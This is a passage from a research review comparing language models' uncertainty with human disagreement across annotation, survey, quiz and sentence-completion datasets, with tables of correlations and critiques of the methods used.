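Alies and colleagues then used the entropies to flag disputed texts, counting a text as disputed if there was almost any disagreement among its annotators. The ensemble was wrong about 41% of the time on average, compared with 51% for random guesses. A stronger baseline is to call every text undisputed. That would be wrong for 43% of the film reviews, while the ensemble was wrong for 40%. For hate speech, the figures are 46% and 43%. Unlike a constant answer, the ensemble can be used to choose which texts to check, but the choices will often be wrong.

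### Moral values

Falk and Lapesa found much larger differences between datasets than between good methods. They used tweets and Reddit posts that annotators had labelled with moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and arguments labelled from a list of 20 human values. A text can have several labels, as in GoEmotions, but Falk and Lapesa treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the entropies. If every annotator chooses both care and fairness, the entropy is zero, as it should be when everybody agrees.

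They trained RoBERTa and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned language model from Google, in several ways:

| Model and training | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa ensemble, majority labels | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.505 |
| RoBERTa, label distributions | 0.253 | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Flan-T5, majority labels | 0.070 | 0.351 | 0.322 |
| Flan-T5, each annotator's labels | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.003 |
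| Flan-T5, predicts how many people chose each label | 0.092 | 0.202 | 0.478 |

RoBERTa trained on label distributions had the highest rho on all three datasets, but on tweets the ensemble trained only on majority labels did almost as well. The same kind of training gave RoBERTa a rho of 0.25 on arguments and 0.54 on tweets, so a single figure for RoBERTa would mean very little.

Flan-T5 did badly when Falk and Lapesa trained it on each annotator's labels separately. They had expected its sampled answers to vary as the annotators' did, but found no correlation on tweets. Some Flan-T5 results also varied greatly between training runs. One result for tweets, 0.322, has a spread of ±0.209, so its position in the table could easily change.

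To find out where the disagreement came from, Falk and Lapesa measured features of each text, such as its length, readability, emotional tone and use of irony. Together these features explained about 3% of the variation in human entropy for arguments, 10% for Reddit posts and 18% for tweets, where features related to complexity accounted for more than half of the explained variation. RoBERTa's rho also rises from arguments to Reddit posts to tweets. With only three datasets this could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the models partly relied on features of the wording that also affect people.

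Falk and Lapesa suggest that the arguments had less of this kind of variation because they were better written and their annotators had stricter guidelines. The tweets were short and often depended on background knowledge, and their guidelines encouraged annotators to follow their intuition.

Features of the text sometimes had opposite effects on people and models. In the arguments dataset, people disagreed more about longer texts. Models trained to match human disagreement were also more uncertain about longer texts, but models trained on majority labels were less uncertain. Text features explained between 5% and 16% of the variation in model uncertainty, compared with about 3% of the variation in human disagreement. The models evidently responded to cues that mattered much less to the annotators.

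Here too, the model closest to the human distributions was not always the best at ranking items by disagreement. On arguments, the version of Flan-T5 that predicted how many people chose each label had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.138, but a rho of only 0.092. RoBERTa trained on label distributions had a nearly identical divergence of 0.142 and a rho of 0.253.

### Confident disagreement about text and images

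All these studies infer disagreement from people's labels and do not record how sure anyone was. Riedler and colleagues asked five annotators to explain each label and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 6. The 225 NLI items came from SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, so each annotator could judge the same hypothesis twice, first with the caption and later with the original photograph.

Disagreement was higher with photographs than with captions on 85 items and lower on 63, even though a photograph contains details that a caption leaves out and that might settle a disagreement. Mean human entropy was 0.47 bits for captions and 0.54 for photographs, a difference that could be due to chance. In one item, the caption mentions a man, a gun and a dog, and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. All five annotators chose neutral based on the caption. After seeing the photograph,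 two still chose neutral, two chose contradiction and one chose entailment. The annotator who chose entailment focused on the man hunting, while the two who chose contradiction said that he was shooting, not posing.

Annotators were less confident where they disagreed, but not by much:

| Votes | Mean confidence, text | Mean confidence, image |
|---|---|---|
| 5-0-0 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4-1-0 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
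| 3-2-0 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 3-1-1 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| 2-2-1 | 4.75 | 4.62 |

The last two rows have at most 11 items each, so the comparison between unanimous items and 3-2 splits is the most reliable. On the text items, confidence falls from 5.39 to 4.67, which is still well above the middle of the scale. If most splits came from people who could have chosen either label, we would expect much lower confidence. The results fit better with the explanation that people had each settled on a different reading.

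There are two reasons for caution. The averages cover all five annotators, so they could hide hesitation by a minority. NLI also has a neutral label, so annotators can be confident that the premise leaves the hypothesis uncertain. In another item, the premise describes a dog playing with a football and the hypothesis is that the dog is happy. Three annotators chose neutral because nobody can be certain how a dog feels, and two chose entailment because a dog at play is probably happy. All five kept their labels when they saw the photograph. They may have had the same opinion about the dog and disagreed only about how much evidence entailment requires.

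Confident disagreement makes the entropy test harder for a model. If three annotators are sure of one label and two are sure of another, a model that imitates any one of them well will have low entropy. To match the group's higher entropy, the model would have to represent the differences between annotators.

In the 13 vision-language models that Riedler and colleagues tested, entropy correlated only weakly with human uncertainty, with a median rho of 0.235 for text and 0.147 for images. These medians appear to combine two human measures, label entropy and low confidence, rather than using entropy alone. The researchers report that 88% of the text correlations were statistically significant, which matches 23 out of 26 (two for each model) but no whole number out of 13.

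With 225 items, a correlation has to be above about 0.13 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the typical image result only just passes. The 13 models also aren't 13 independent tests, because they all answered the same questions and were compared with the same votes.

The lower correlation for images may reflect the models' ability to read a picture more than their knowledge of people. The models matched the majority label on 70% to 91% of the text items but only 45% to 62% of the images. When most people thought a photograph contradicted the hypothesis, no model was right more than 42% of the time. The mix of labels also differed, with a neutral majority for most text items and a more even spread over the three labels for images. But accuracy was also lower for images among the 81 items whose photographs had a neutral majority, so the mix of labels cannot be the whole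 explanation.

Rho also does not reflect large differences in how certain the models were. On the text items, average entropy was 1% of the maximum for Gemma-3-27B, 51% for LLaVA-OneVision-4B and about 30% for the annotators. The average entropy gap was therefore about −0.45 bits for Gemma, which was far too certain, and +0.35 bits for LLaVA, which was far too uncertain.

Riedler and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, which measures uncertainty without using entropy. It uses a separate set of labelled items to choose a probability threshold, then lists every label above it. They set the threshold so that the list should contain the correct label about 90% of the time. A longer list means the model is more uncertain, but list length was also only weakly related to human uncertainty. For one model, the list had a single label on every text item, so rho was undefined.

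### Semantic entropy and grading

Entropy is harder to define when a model writes an explanation instead of choosing a label. Two explanations can use different words and mean the same thing, so counting every distinct text as a separate answer would make nearly every model look uncertain. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the texts by meaning and taking the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares of the texts. Usually, another model call checks whether two texts entail each other, and those that do go into the same group.

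Iyer and colleagues used this method on 2,750 short answers by school students, each graded by two people. They gave GPT-4 the question, the grading criteria and the student's answer, but not the human scores, and had it write six explanations of up to 30 words. GPT-4 then grouped the explanations by meaning. Semantic entropy is zero if all six make the same point, and 1.33 nats if they fall into four groups of two, two, one and one.

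The correlation between semantic entropy and the gap between the two graders' scores was 0.171. Average semantic entropy was 0.42 for answers with a small gap, 0.58 for those with a medium gap and 0.84 for those with a large one, although the last group had only 63 answers. When an answer on which the graders strongly disagreed was paired with one on which they did not, the disputed answer had higher semantic entropy about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Length and average score explained little of the relationship, since the Pearson correlation fell only from 0.172 to 0.160 when the researchers controlled for both.

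Rho varied widely between subjects. It was 0.225 in biology and 0.205 in English, but 0.015 in English language arts and −0.004 in science. Iyer and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy works better for subjects that call for interpretation than for those with strict grading criteria. That explanation fits the results poorly, because language arts usually requires more interpretation than biology. The particular questions in each subject may matter more than the subject itself.

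A more basic problem is that different explanations can justify the same score. One student was asked to compare pandas and koalas with pythons. One of GPT-4's explanations was that the answer did not mention pythons, and another was that it described diets without contrasting them. Both are reasons to take off marks. The semantic entropy was 1.33 even though the two graders gave the same score. Conversely, for an answer about an experiment with plastics, all the explanations made the same point but the graders disagreed.

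The entropy of GPT-4's explanations may therefore measure how many faults or strengths an answer has rather than whether its score is in doubt. Calculating the entropy of GPT-4's scores too would help to separate the two. It would also show whether the explanations add anything, since scores are easier to collect. GPT-4's average score for an answer exactly matched each grader's score only a little more than half the time, so its difficulty with grading could also have affected the result.

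Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, used semantic entropy in a competition to predict how acceptable people would find each NLI label. They had a language model write explanations for a given label and measured how much the explanations varied in meaning. Their system tied for first place on the part of the task that scored predicted label distributions. The system also used the NLI texts and the explanations themselves as inputs, so this result does not show how much semantic entropy contributed.

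### Ratings of chatbot answers

People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. Wang and colleagues tested whether model judges are less certain in those cases. They took 961 comparisons, each judged by more than one person, from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B judged the same answers, and the researchers measured each model's certainty from the probabilities of the tokens that expressed its verdict.

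They measured disagreement by standard deviation instead of entropy. Suppose a preference for answer A counts as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for B as 1. If half of the people prefer A and half prefer B, the standard deviation is 0.5. If half prefer A and half call it a tie, it is 0.25. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Counting opposite preferences as a bigger disagreement makes sense for ratings, but it means that the results are not directly comparable with entropy correlations.

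When the models gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning first, the rank correlations were:

| How the model judged | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored each answer separately | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Scored both answers together | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Chose the better answer | 0.27 | −0.04 |

The same Llama model could therefore seem to have some information about disagreement or none, depending on how the researchers asked for its judgment. It also judged poorly when asked to choose the better answer directly.

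Wang and colleagues were surprised that scoring each answer separately worked at all, because the model never saw the two answers together. A likely reason is that people disagree more when two answers are about equally good. If a model gives both answers similar scores, the result of the comparison is uncertain too. The correlation could then come from recognising that two answers are similar in quality, without the model knowing why people's preferences differ.

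The researchers also used 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, which several people had rated on five qualities. For GPT-4o, rho was 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence, but close to zero for complexity and verbosity. Llama showed the same pattern with lower correlations. The model rated all five qualities in a single output, so its earlier ratings might have made it more certain about the later ones. But its ratings for complexity and verbosity were about as spread out as the others, which counts against this explanation for the near-zero correlations.

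Wang and colleagues found no correlation on a separate set of preferences between HelpSteer2 answers. Both models strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt. If a model's probabilities depend mostly on which answer comes first, their spread contains little information about the answers.

Reward models score answers to guide a chatbot's training. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models, which output a single score, gave similar rewards whether annotators agreed or disagreed. The researchers also trained reward models to predict a distribution, such as an average reward and a variance, and these could identify answers that divided the annotators. As with the classifiers trained on label distributions, this ability reflects the training.

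*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected far more judgments per item. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 25 compared the answers in each of 500 pairs. The paper measured how well scores from language models, reward models and model judges correlated with the average human rating. The correlations were much lower for the answers whose human ratings had the highest entropy.

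This result concerns the models' scores, not their uncertainty, so it is not a low entropy correlation. Even a good judge might show some of the drop, because when ratings spread across the whole scale, their averages tend to fall near the middle and are less precise, which makes those answers harder to rank. The 25 ratings per answer would still measure human disagreement better for the entropy test than the handful of judgments in MT-Bench. Researchers would only need to record each model's probabilities for all five ratings and compare their entropy with that of the human ratings.

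## Quiz answers, surveys and internal activations

Surveys and quizzes often collect many more answers per question than annotation projects do. A national opinion survey can have thousands of respondents, so the human entropies have almost no sampling noise. But people's answers vary for different reasons, because annotators judge a text, survey respondents give their own opinions, and quiz takers try to answer correctly. When quiz takers disagree, some of them are wrong, so a model that knows the facts should be more certain than they are.

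Most of this evidence comes from three studies by one research group, which calls entropy correlation "uncertainty alignment". The group tested open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest open models have.

### Which tokens count towards the entropy

A model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, not just to the answer letters. Suppose that after a question with four options, the probabilities for the next token are:

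| A | B | C | "The" | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The researchers calculated entropy over several sets of tokens, rescaling the probabilities in each set to add up to one:

- Answer-option entropy uses only the letters A to D. Here it is 1.58 bits.
- Top-k entropy uses the k most probable tokens, whether or not they are answers. With k = 5 the set also includes "The", and the entropy is 1.86 bits.
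- Top-p entropy uses the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.75 the set is A, B and C, and the entropy is 1.34 bits.

Only answer-option entropy covers the same outcomes as human entropy. Top-k entropy can rise because the model gives some probability to opening words such as "The", which don't indicate an answer. Top-p entropy can leave out an answer that some people would choose. With p = 0.5, the set in this example would contain only A, and the entropy would be zero.

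### Opinion surveys

The first study, *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025), used 38 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of US adults, each answered by between 5,079 and 30,861 people. It used questions without a correct answer so that differences in factual knowledge could not affect the comparison. The study asked Llama and Mistral models which answer they most agreed with and compared eight measures of their uncertainty. Top-k entropy with k = 10 matched human entropy best overall, though less well in the larger models.

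Thirty-eight questions are too few to establish either result. With that many, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.7, and comparing eight measures makes it more likely that at least one will correlate strongly by chance.

The second study, Moore, Roberts and Watson's *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), was much larger. It tested ten Llama and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters on 2,998 questions from the Roper Center's archive of US opinion polls. For every model, answer-option entropy, top-k entropy and top-p entropy with p of 0.9 or more each had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.5 with human entropy, well above the 0.2 or so typical of studies with annotators. The correlations also no longer fell as the models got larger.

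Some of this correlation probably comes from the number of answer options, which varied between questions and averaged 3.77. The researchers did not divide the entropies by their maximum, so questions with more options could have higher entropies for both models and people. A model that ignored the question and always gave the letter A twice the probability of each other letter would have an entropy of 0.92 bits with two options, 1.5 with three and 2.25 with five. People's answers also tend to spread out more when there are more options, so this model's entropy would correlate positively with human entropy even though the model ignored every question.

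*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses normalised entropy to avoid this problem when comparing survey questions. Repeating the Roper analysis with normalised entropies, or separately for each number of options, would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Matching uncertainty without matching answers

The models in the Roper study were poor at predicting which answers people preferred. Their top answer matched the most popular human answer on 27% to 43% of questions. Moore and colleagues put the chance level at 26.5%, which is 1 divided by the average number of options. But the correct chance level is the average of 1/n over all questions, where n is the number of options, and this is higher whenever n varies. For example, with one two-option question and one six-option question, the average n is four, so their method gives 25%,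 but random guesses would match the most popular answer 33% of the time. The weakest models may therefore have done no better than chance.

The researchers also compared models' full preference rankings with people's. They measured the share of option pairs that a model and people ranked in opposite orders, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking. The models averaged between 0.44 and 0.51.

The imaginary model that prefers the letter A would produce both results. The researchers shuffled the options for each question, so A would fall on a random answer, while the model's entropy would still rise with the number of options. A more favourable explanation is that a model may recognise that a question has several reasonable answers without knowing which is most popular. Someone from another country might correctly guess that Americans disagree about a policy without knowing which side has more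 support.

Researchers could help distinguish between these explanations by asking each question with the options in several orders and averaging the results, which would largely cancel a preference for particular letters. If the entropy correlation remained after this and the control for the number of options, the second explanation would be more convincing.

*Beyond Averages* (2026) found the opposite mismatch. Several models reproduced people's preferences among combinations of brand and promotion, with correlations above 0.85, but the models' answers generally varied too little.

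Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model now mainly of historical interest, on 498 contentious survey questions. The distance between its answers and people's increased with the entropy of people's answers. This tends to happen with any model that concentrates on one answer, because people's answers move further from a single option as they spread out.

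### Thirty models and three kinds of question

In the third study, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used three datasets with human answers and reported Spearman's rho between human entropy and each measure of model uncertainty, this time normalising the entropies.

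| Dataset | Questions | Human answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQA | 8,724 opinion questions, about five options each | About 89 people per question | Consistent but very weak |
| CamChoice | 504 reading questions, four options each | Learners of English | Present for only some models and measures |
| Coane | 421 general-knowledge questions, four options each | Older adults | Clearest of the three, weak to moderate |

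ProtoQA uses questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach. Nearly all its correlations were statistically significant, but this means little because with 8,724 questions, even a correlation of about 0.02 would pass the usual 5% test. The tasks also differed, since survey respondents came up with the answers themselves, while the models picked a letter from the finished list.

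ProtoQA and the Roper polls both ask for opinions, yet the correlations were far lower on ProtoQA. We would expect this if the number of options had raised the Roper correlations, since normalisation removes most of that effect. But the questions are also very different, so the comparison does not show whether the number of options caused the gap.

The Coane questions gave the clearest correlation, but they are the least useful for studying differences of opinion because they ask for facts, such as which band Paul McCartney belonged to. Obscure facts are hard for people to remember and appear less often in a model's training text, so people and models will both be less certain about them. This shared difficulty, described earlier, could account for the whole correlation on these questions.

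The correlation nearly vanished when the models had to write their own answers to the Coane questions. Only Falcon 3 10B showed a significant relationship, and it disappeared when the researchers ignored text that the model had generated after its answer. However, for open-ended answers the researchers also changed the human measure from the entropy of people's answers to their average response time. Response time had correlated only sporadically with model uncertainty on the multiple-choice version, so this change may explain some of the drop.

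Moore and colleagues also found that the models were fairly well calibrated on the Coane questions. Every model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less with at least one measure of uncertainty, compared with 0.226 for people's entropy. They conclude that the models tend to be better calibrated than people, but they calculated the two errors differently. For the models, they grouped questions by confidence and compared average confidence with average accuracy in each group, which lets errors cancel. For people, they compared confidence and accuracy on each question. If confidence is 0.7 on two questions and accuracy is 0.5 on one and 0.9 on the other, the grouped error is zero but the question-by-question error is 0.2.

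### Reading tests and wrong answers

The weak results on the reading questions may be partly due to who took the tests. CamChoice covers four levels of English, and learners at each level answered questions written for that level. Questions on a hard text answered by advanced learners can therefore have the same human entropy as questions on an easy text answered by less advanced learners. A model's ability is the same for both texts, so its entropy may differ even when the learners' entropy does not. Calculating rho separately for each level would remove most of this problem.

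Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, did analyse the levels separately. They tested 18 instruction-tuned models on the same 504 questions and on 549 questions from US national school tests. For each question, they compared the model's probability for the correct answer with the share of test takers who got it right. At the lowest of the four English levels, Pearson's correlation was between 0.32 and 0.56, depending on the model. Correlations were mostly weaker at the other levels and on the school tests. On some fourth-grade history questions, several models gave the correct answer a higher probability when the question was harder for pupils.

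Human entropy also depends on how the wrong answers spread. If half of the test takers are right and the rest all choose the same wrong answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If the rest split evenly over three wrong answers, it is 1.79 bits. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that gave the correct answer a fixed probability and split the remainder equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models came significantly closer to people's answers than this baseline, and only at the lowest English level, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's temperature on the same questions to give it the best chance. The models therefore had little information about which wrong answers attract people.

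### Model size and instruction tuning

In the 30-model study, larger models got more factual questions right, but they were not consistently better at ranking questions by human entropy.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found a clear benefit from size on a related task. They tested 45 models, with up to 405 billion parameters, on 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and ChaosNLI. The models had to predict how a group of people would answer. The score is based on total variation distance:

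score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / average distance of equal probabilities from people)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores about 0 on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Within each model family, larger models generally scored higher.

The two results are compatible. A low distance requires a model to know which answers are popular, and the Roper study also found that larger models matched people's top answer more often. A model could get better at identifying popular answers without getting better at ranking questions by how much people disagree. The studies covered different model sizes, so a benefit from size could also appear above 13 billion parameters.

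On the Coane questions, instruction tuning lowered the entropy correlation for nearly every measure of uncertainty. Moore and colleagues compared each base model with its tuned version using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs tend to go in one direction. Calibration on these questions also got worse by many measures.

Tuned models are usually more confident, but that alone would not explain a lower rho. Lowering the temperature also makes a model more confident, and it usually barely changes how the questions rank by entropy. Tuning must therefore have changed the probabilities more on some questions than on others. Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the researchers gave tuned models the questions in a chat format and wrote the start of each answer.

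In the Roper study, all five tuned models matched people's favourite answer more often than their base versions did. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. They attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, which makes models follow the instructions better but leaves their predictions with too little entropy.

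Hu and colleagues obtained the distribution from token probabilities for base models, but asked tuned models to state the percentages because this worked substantially better with those models. The 30-model study used token probabilities for both, which may underestimate what tuned models can predict about people.

### Reading human entropy from a model's activations

A model may contain information about a question that does not affect its answer probabilities. As it processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Moore and colleagues tested whether these numbers could predict human entropy by training a simple model, known as a probe, on the Coane questions:

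1. Give the language model a multiple-choice question and record each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt.
2. Divide the 421 questions into ten groups of about 42.
3. For one layer, fit a linear regression on nine of the groups. The regression gives each activation a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to human entropy.
4. Use those weights to predict human entropy for the remaining group.
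5. Repeat until every group has been the test group once, then calculate Pearson's correlation between predicted and actual entropy.
6. Do the same for every other layer.

The regression has to be tested on questions it wasn't trained on. A layer can have thousands of activations, so with only about 380 training questions, the regression could fit their entropies perfectly even if the activations contained no useful information.

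In nearly every model, the probe on the best layer gave a much higher correlation than any measure based on output probabilities. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe reached about 0.6 and the best output measure reached 0.32. However, the probe's figure is a Pearson correlation and the output measure's is a Spearman correlation. The two can be close, as they were in Kohli's experiment, but without both figures for the same predictions, we cannot say how much of the gap would remain if both methods were scored with the same type of correlation.

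The probe also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on human entropies, while the output measures had no such training. A fairer test would train a regression on the output measures too. Moore and colleagues did this in the first survey study, and their combination of several output measures reached a correlation of about 0.5 on questions outside the training set, though with only 38 questions in total. Choosing the best layer after seeing all the test results also favours the probe slightly.

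Even a fair comparison would show only that human entropy can be decoded from the activations, not that the language model represents human disagreement or uses it. Activations contain information about many features of a question, such as its topic and how famous the people in it are. Older adults probably agree more about famous people, so a regression could predict the entropy of their answers by giving weight to fame. The link between fame and disagreement would then come from the regression's training data, and the language model might never make that link itself.

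*Masked by Consensus* (2026) examines whether probes can predict a model's correct answers, comparing probes trained on the model's own activations with probes trained on other models' activations. The same comparison would be a useful control when predicting human entropy. If another model's activations predicted it just as well, the probe would probably be using general information about the question. A regression on simple features, such as topic and length, would be another good baseline.

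To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers would have to change its activations. They could shift the activations in the direction the probe associates with higher human entropy and see whether the answer probabilities spread out. If the probabilities stayed the same, the information the probe found would not affect the answer, at least along that direction. Moore and colleagues suggest this kind of experiment as future work.

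They also trained probes to predict response time, which they treat as a measure of individual uncertainty. These probes did worse than the entropy probes. Their correlations stayed fairly flat across layers, while those of the entropy probes tended to rise from the middle layers onwards. The researchers conclude that models represent group uncertainty differently from individual uncertainty. But response time also depends on reading speed and question length, so it may simply be harder to predict.

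### Sentence completion

Language researchers have long measured human entropy by asking people to finish a sentence with the first word that comes to mind. This is called a cloze task, and it suits language models because they are first trained to predict the next word. Entropy can be much higher than in a multiple-choice test because there is no fixed list of answers.

In *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026) first examined how many human answers such a test needs. They used 476 German and 3,085 English sentences, each with at least 100 answers. They added the answers in 1,000 random orders and counted a sentence's entropy as stable once its average changed by less than 0.005 bits per extra answer. Of the sentences whose entropy became stable, 90% reached that point within 81 answers in English and 111 in German.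 Sentences with less than 1 bit of entropy needed about 20 answers on average, while those with more than 2.5 bits needed 67 in English and 87 in German.

An entropy estimate can be stable and still be biased. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the formula for small panels implies, the remaining bias is roughly n times the change per answer. An entropy that becomes stable at 87 answers could therefore be about 0.4 bits too low (87 × 0.005).

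The ranking of the sentences by entropy is much more reliable. In *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, the source of the German sentences, entropies from people who read the sentences and people who heard them correlated at 0.96, even though the listeners' entropies were 0.31 bits higher on average. Noise in the human answers would therefore barely limit a model's correlation on these sentences.

Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues then compared several models with people. The newest was GPT-4o, released in 2024. They told it to simulate 100 people from different backgrounds and calculated its entropy in two ways, from the probabilities of its 20 most likely tokens and from 100 sampled answers. They also tried two prompts. In the first, they asked for one possible word and encouraged the model to consider creative answers and mistakes. In the second, they asked for exactly one plausible next word.

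Instead of rho, the study reports the concordance correlation, which is 1 only if the two sets of entropies are identical:

concordance = 2rσ<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>m</sub> / (σ<sub>h</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>m</sub><sup>2</sup> + (μ<sub>h</sub> − μ<sub>m</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

Here r is Pearson's correlation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropies for humans (h) and the model (m). Suppose a model's entropy is 1.4 bits too high for every sentence, and the standard deviation is 1.6 bits for both humans and the model. The model ranks the sentences correctly, so its rho is 1, but its concordance is only 0.72.

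| GPT-4o | Mean entropy gap, English | Concordance, English | Mean entropy gap, German | Concordance, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, first prompt | −0.40 | 0.41 | −1.04 | 0.48 |
| Token probabilities, second prompt | −1.54 | 0.23 | −1.80 | 0.33 |
| Samples, first prompt | +1.06 | 0.34 | +1.41 | 0.42 |
| Samples, second prompt | −0.61 | 0.51 | −0.80 | 0.69 |

The best concordances are well above those of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which scored 0.23 in English and 0.27 in German. But the results depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's sampled answers varied too much with the first prompt and too little with the second, so a claim that the model is overconfident applies only to a particular prompt and method.

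The token-probability method uses only twenty tokens, so the entropy it measures cannot exceed 4.32 bits, while human entropy in the German database reached 6.60. The researchers recommend this method for estimating the entropy of individual sentences as closely as possible. It had the smallest average error in English (0.88 bits, against 0.98 for sampling), but sampling was more accurate in German (1.05 bits, against 1.30).

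The errors on individual sentences can be large. For "The elite country club was luxurious and", people gave many different endings, with an entropy of 4.29 bits, and the most common, "expensive", made up only 26% of answers. GPT-4o chose "exclusive" in 96% of its samples, for an entropy of 0.30 bits. For "The mother was against swearing, calling it a", 86% of people wrote "sin", while GPT-4o's most frequent answer made up only 23% of its samples.

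Two distributions can have equal entropy but favor different answers, as the researchers warn. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of individual words. They used the same English sentences and Pythia, a family of base models. The best model had 2.8 billion parameters, and its ranking of people's answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. It gave popular answers too little probability, assigning about 25% on average to words that about 75% of people had chosen. The match generally improved with model size, which again suggests that larger models learn more about which answers people give, even where entropy correlation does not improve.

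Each person gives only one answer in a cloze task, and *Clozing the Gap* (2026) points out that this answer does not fully represent what the person expects. So here too, human entropy combines individual doubt with differences between people.

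## Experiments that change how models are asked or trained

Asking a language model what share of people would give each label tests its knowledge of disagreement more directly than asking for its own label many times. Repeated labeling tests whether the model's answers vary as people's do, but a model that applies the guidelines consistently may give the same label every time even if it has learned that people disagree about such items.

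A new prompt or training method can improve the ranking of items by disagreement, the size of the predicted splits, or both. Moving every prediction towards 50% brings a model closer to the human splits on disputed items but does not help identify those items.

### Sampling answers and stating shares

Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, asked early instruction-tuned models only for a label on each ChaosNLI item. They estimated each model's distribution over labels from its token probabilities and from at least 100 sampled answers. Both methods estimate the same probabilities, so they should agree if the prompt and temperature are the same. The two methods gave similar distances for GPT-3, whose average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human distribution was 0.330 with token probabilities and 0.334 with samples. They gave different distances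 for Stable Vicuna, a small open chatbot, at 0.328 and 0.504.

GPT-3's entropy was below 0.1 on most items, while human entropy was mostly between 0.8 and 1 on the SNLI and MNLI items. Lee and colleagues saw no relationship between model and human entropy in their plots, whatever the likely cause of the disagreement. On the 100 items with the highest human entropy, Stable Vicuna was the closest model to people, with a distance of 0.189 compared with GPT-3's 0.435. But Stable Vicuna was uncertain about nearly everything, and its accuracy on the SNLI items was 34%, about the same as random guessing. The researchers rightly called its result on the disputed items a coincidence.

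A model can describe a distribution correctly but not follow it when answering. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, to draw from a distribution given in the prompt. For five common families of distribution, the model correctly stated the family and parameters at least 90% of the time. Yet when the prompt described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Low entropy in sampled answers is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about how people disagree.

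### Sixty ways of asking about disagreement

Ni and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of prompts. They tested instruction-tuned models that answered directly, the same models prompted to write out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting), and models trained specifically to reason. Each of these three conditions covered five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers included either five labelled examples in the prompt or none, and they got the distribution either by asking the model to state it or by sampling the model's answers. This gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 setups, though they left out sampling for the largest models because of its cost.

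All five datasets have yes-or-no labels. One contains hate speech from the social network Gab, three cover positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in GoEmotions comments, and one contains preferences between HelpSteer2 chatbot answers. The prompts included the original annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider possible disagreement.

The researchers kept only items with at least four annotators and made two test sets from each dataset:

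- The random set has 1,000 items, many of which people agreed on. It can show whether a model separates clear items from disputed ones.
- The high-disagreement set has 200 items. At least two annotators disagreed with the majority on each, and the minority made up between a third and half of the votes.

On the high-disagreement set, the human variance p(1 − p) is always between 0.22 and 0.25, so there is almost no ranking to predict. Ni and colleagues therefore scored this set only by distance, the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares of yes answers. For yes-or-no labels, this equals total variation.

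The table shows how often each change improved the result when everything else stayed the same. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. For model size, it gives the share of setups in which results tended to improve as models got larger.

| Change | Variance correlation, random set | Distance, random set | Distance, high-disagreement set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated instead of sampled distribution | 95%* | 92.5%* | 98.3%* |
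| Reasoning model instead of ordinary model | 40% | 62%* | 18%* |
| Chain-of-thought prompt instead of direct answer | 64%* | 72%* | 70%* |
| Five examples instead of none | 45.3% | 41.3%* | 37.3%* |
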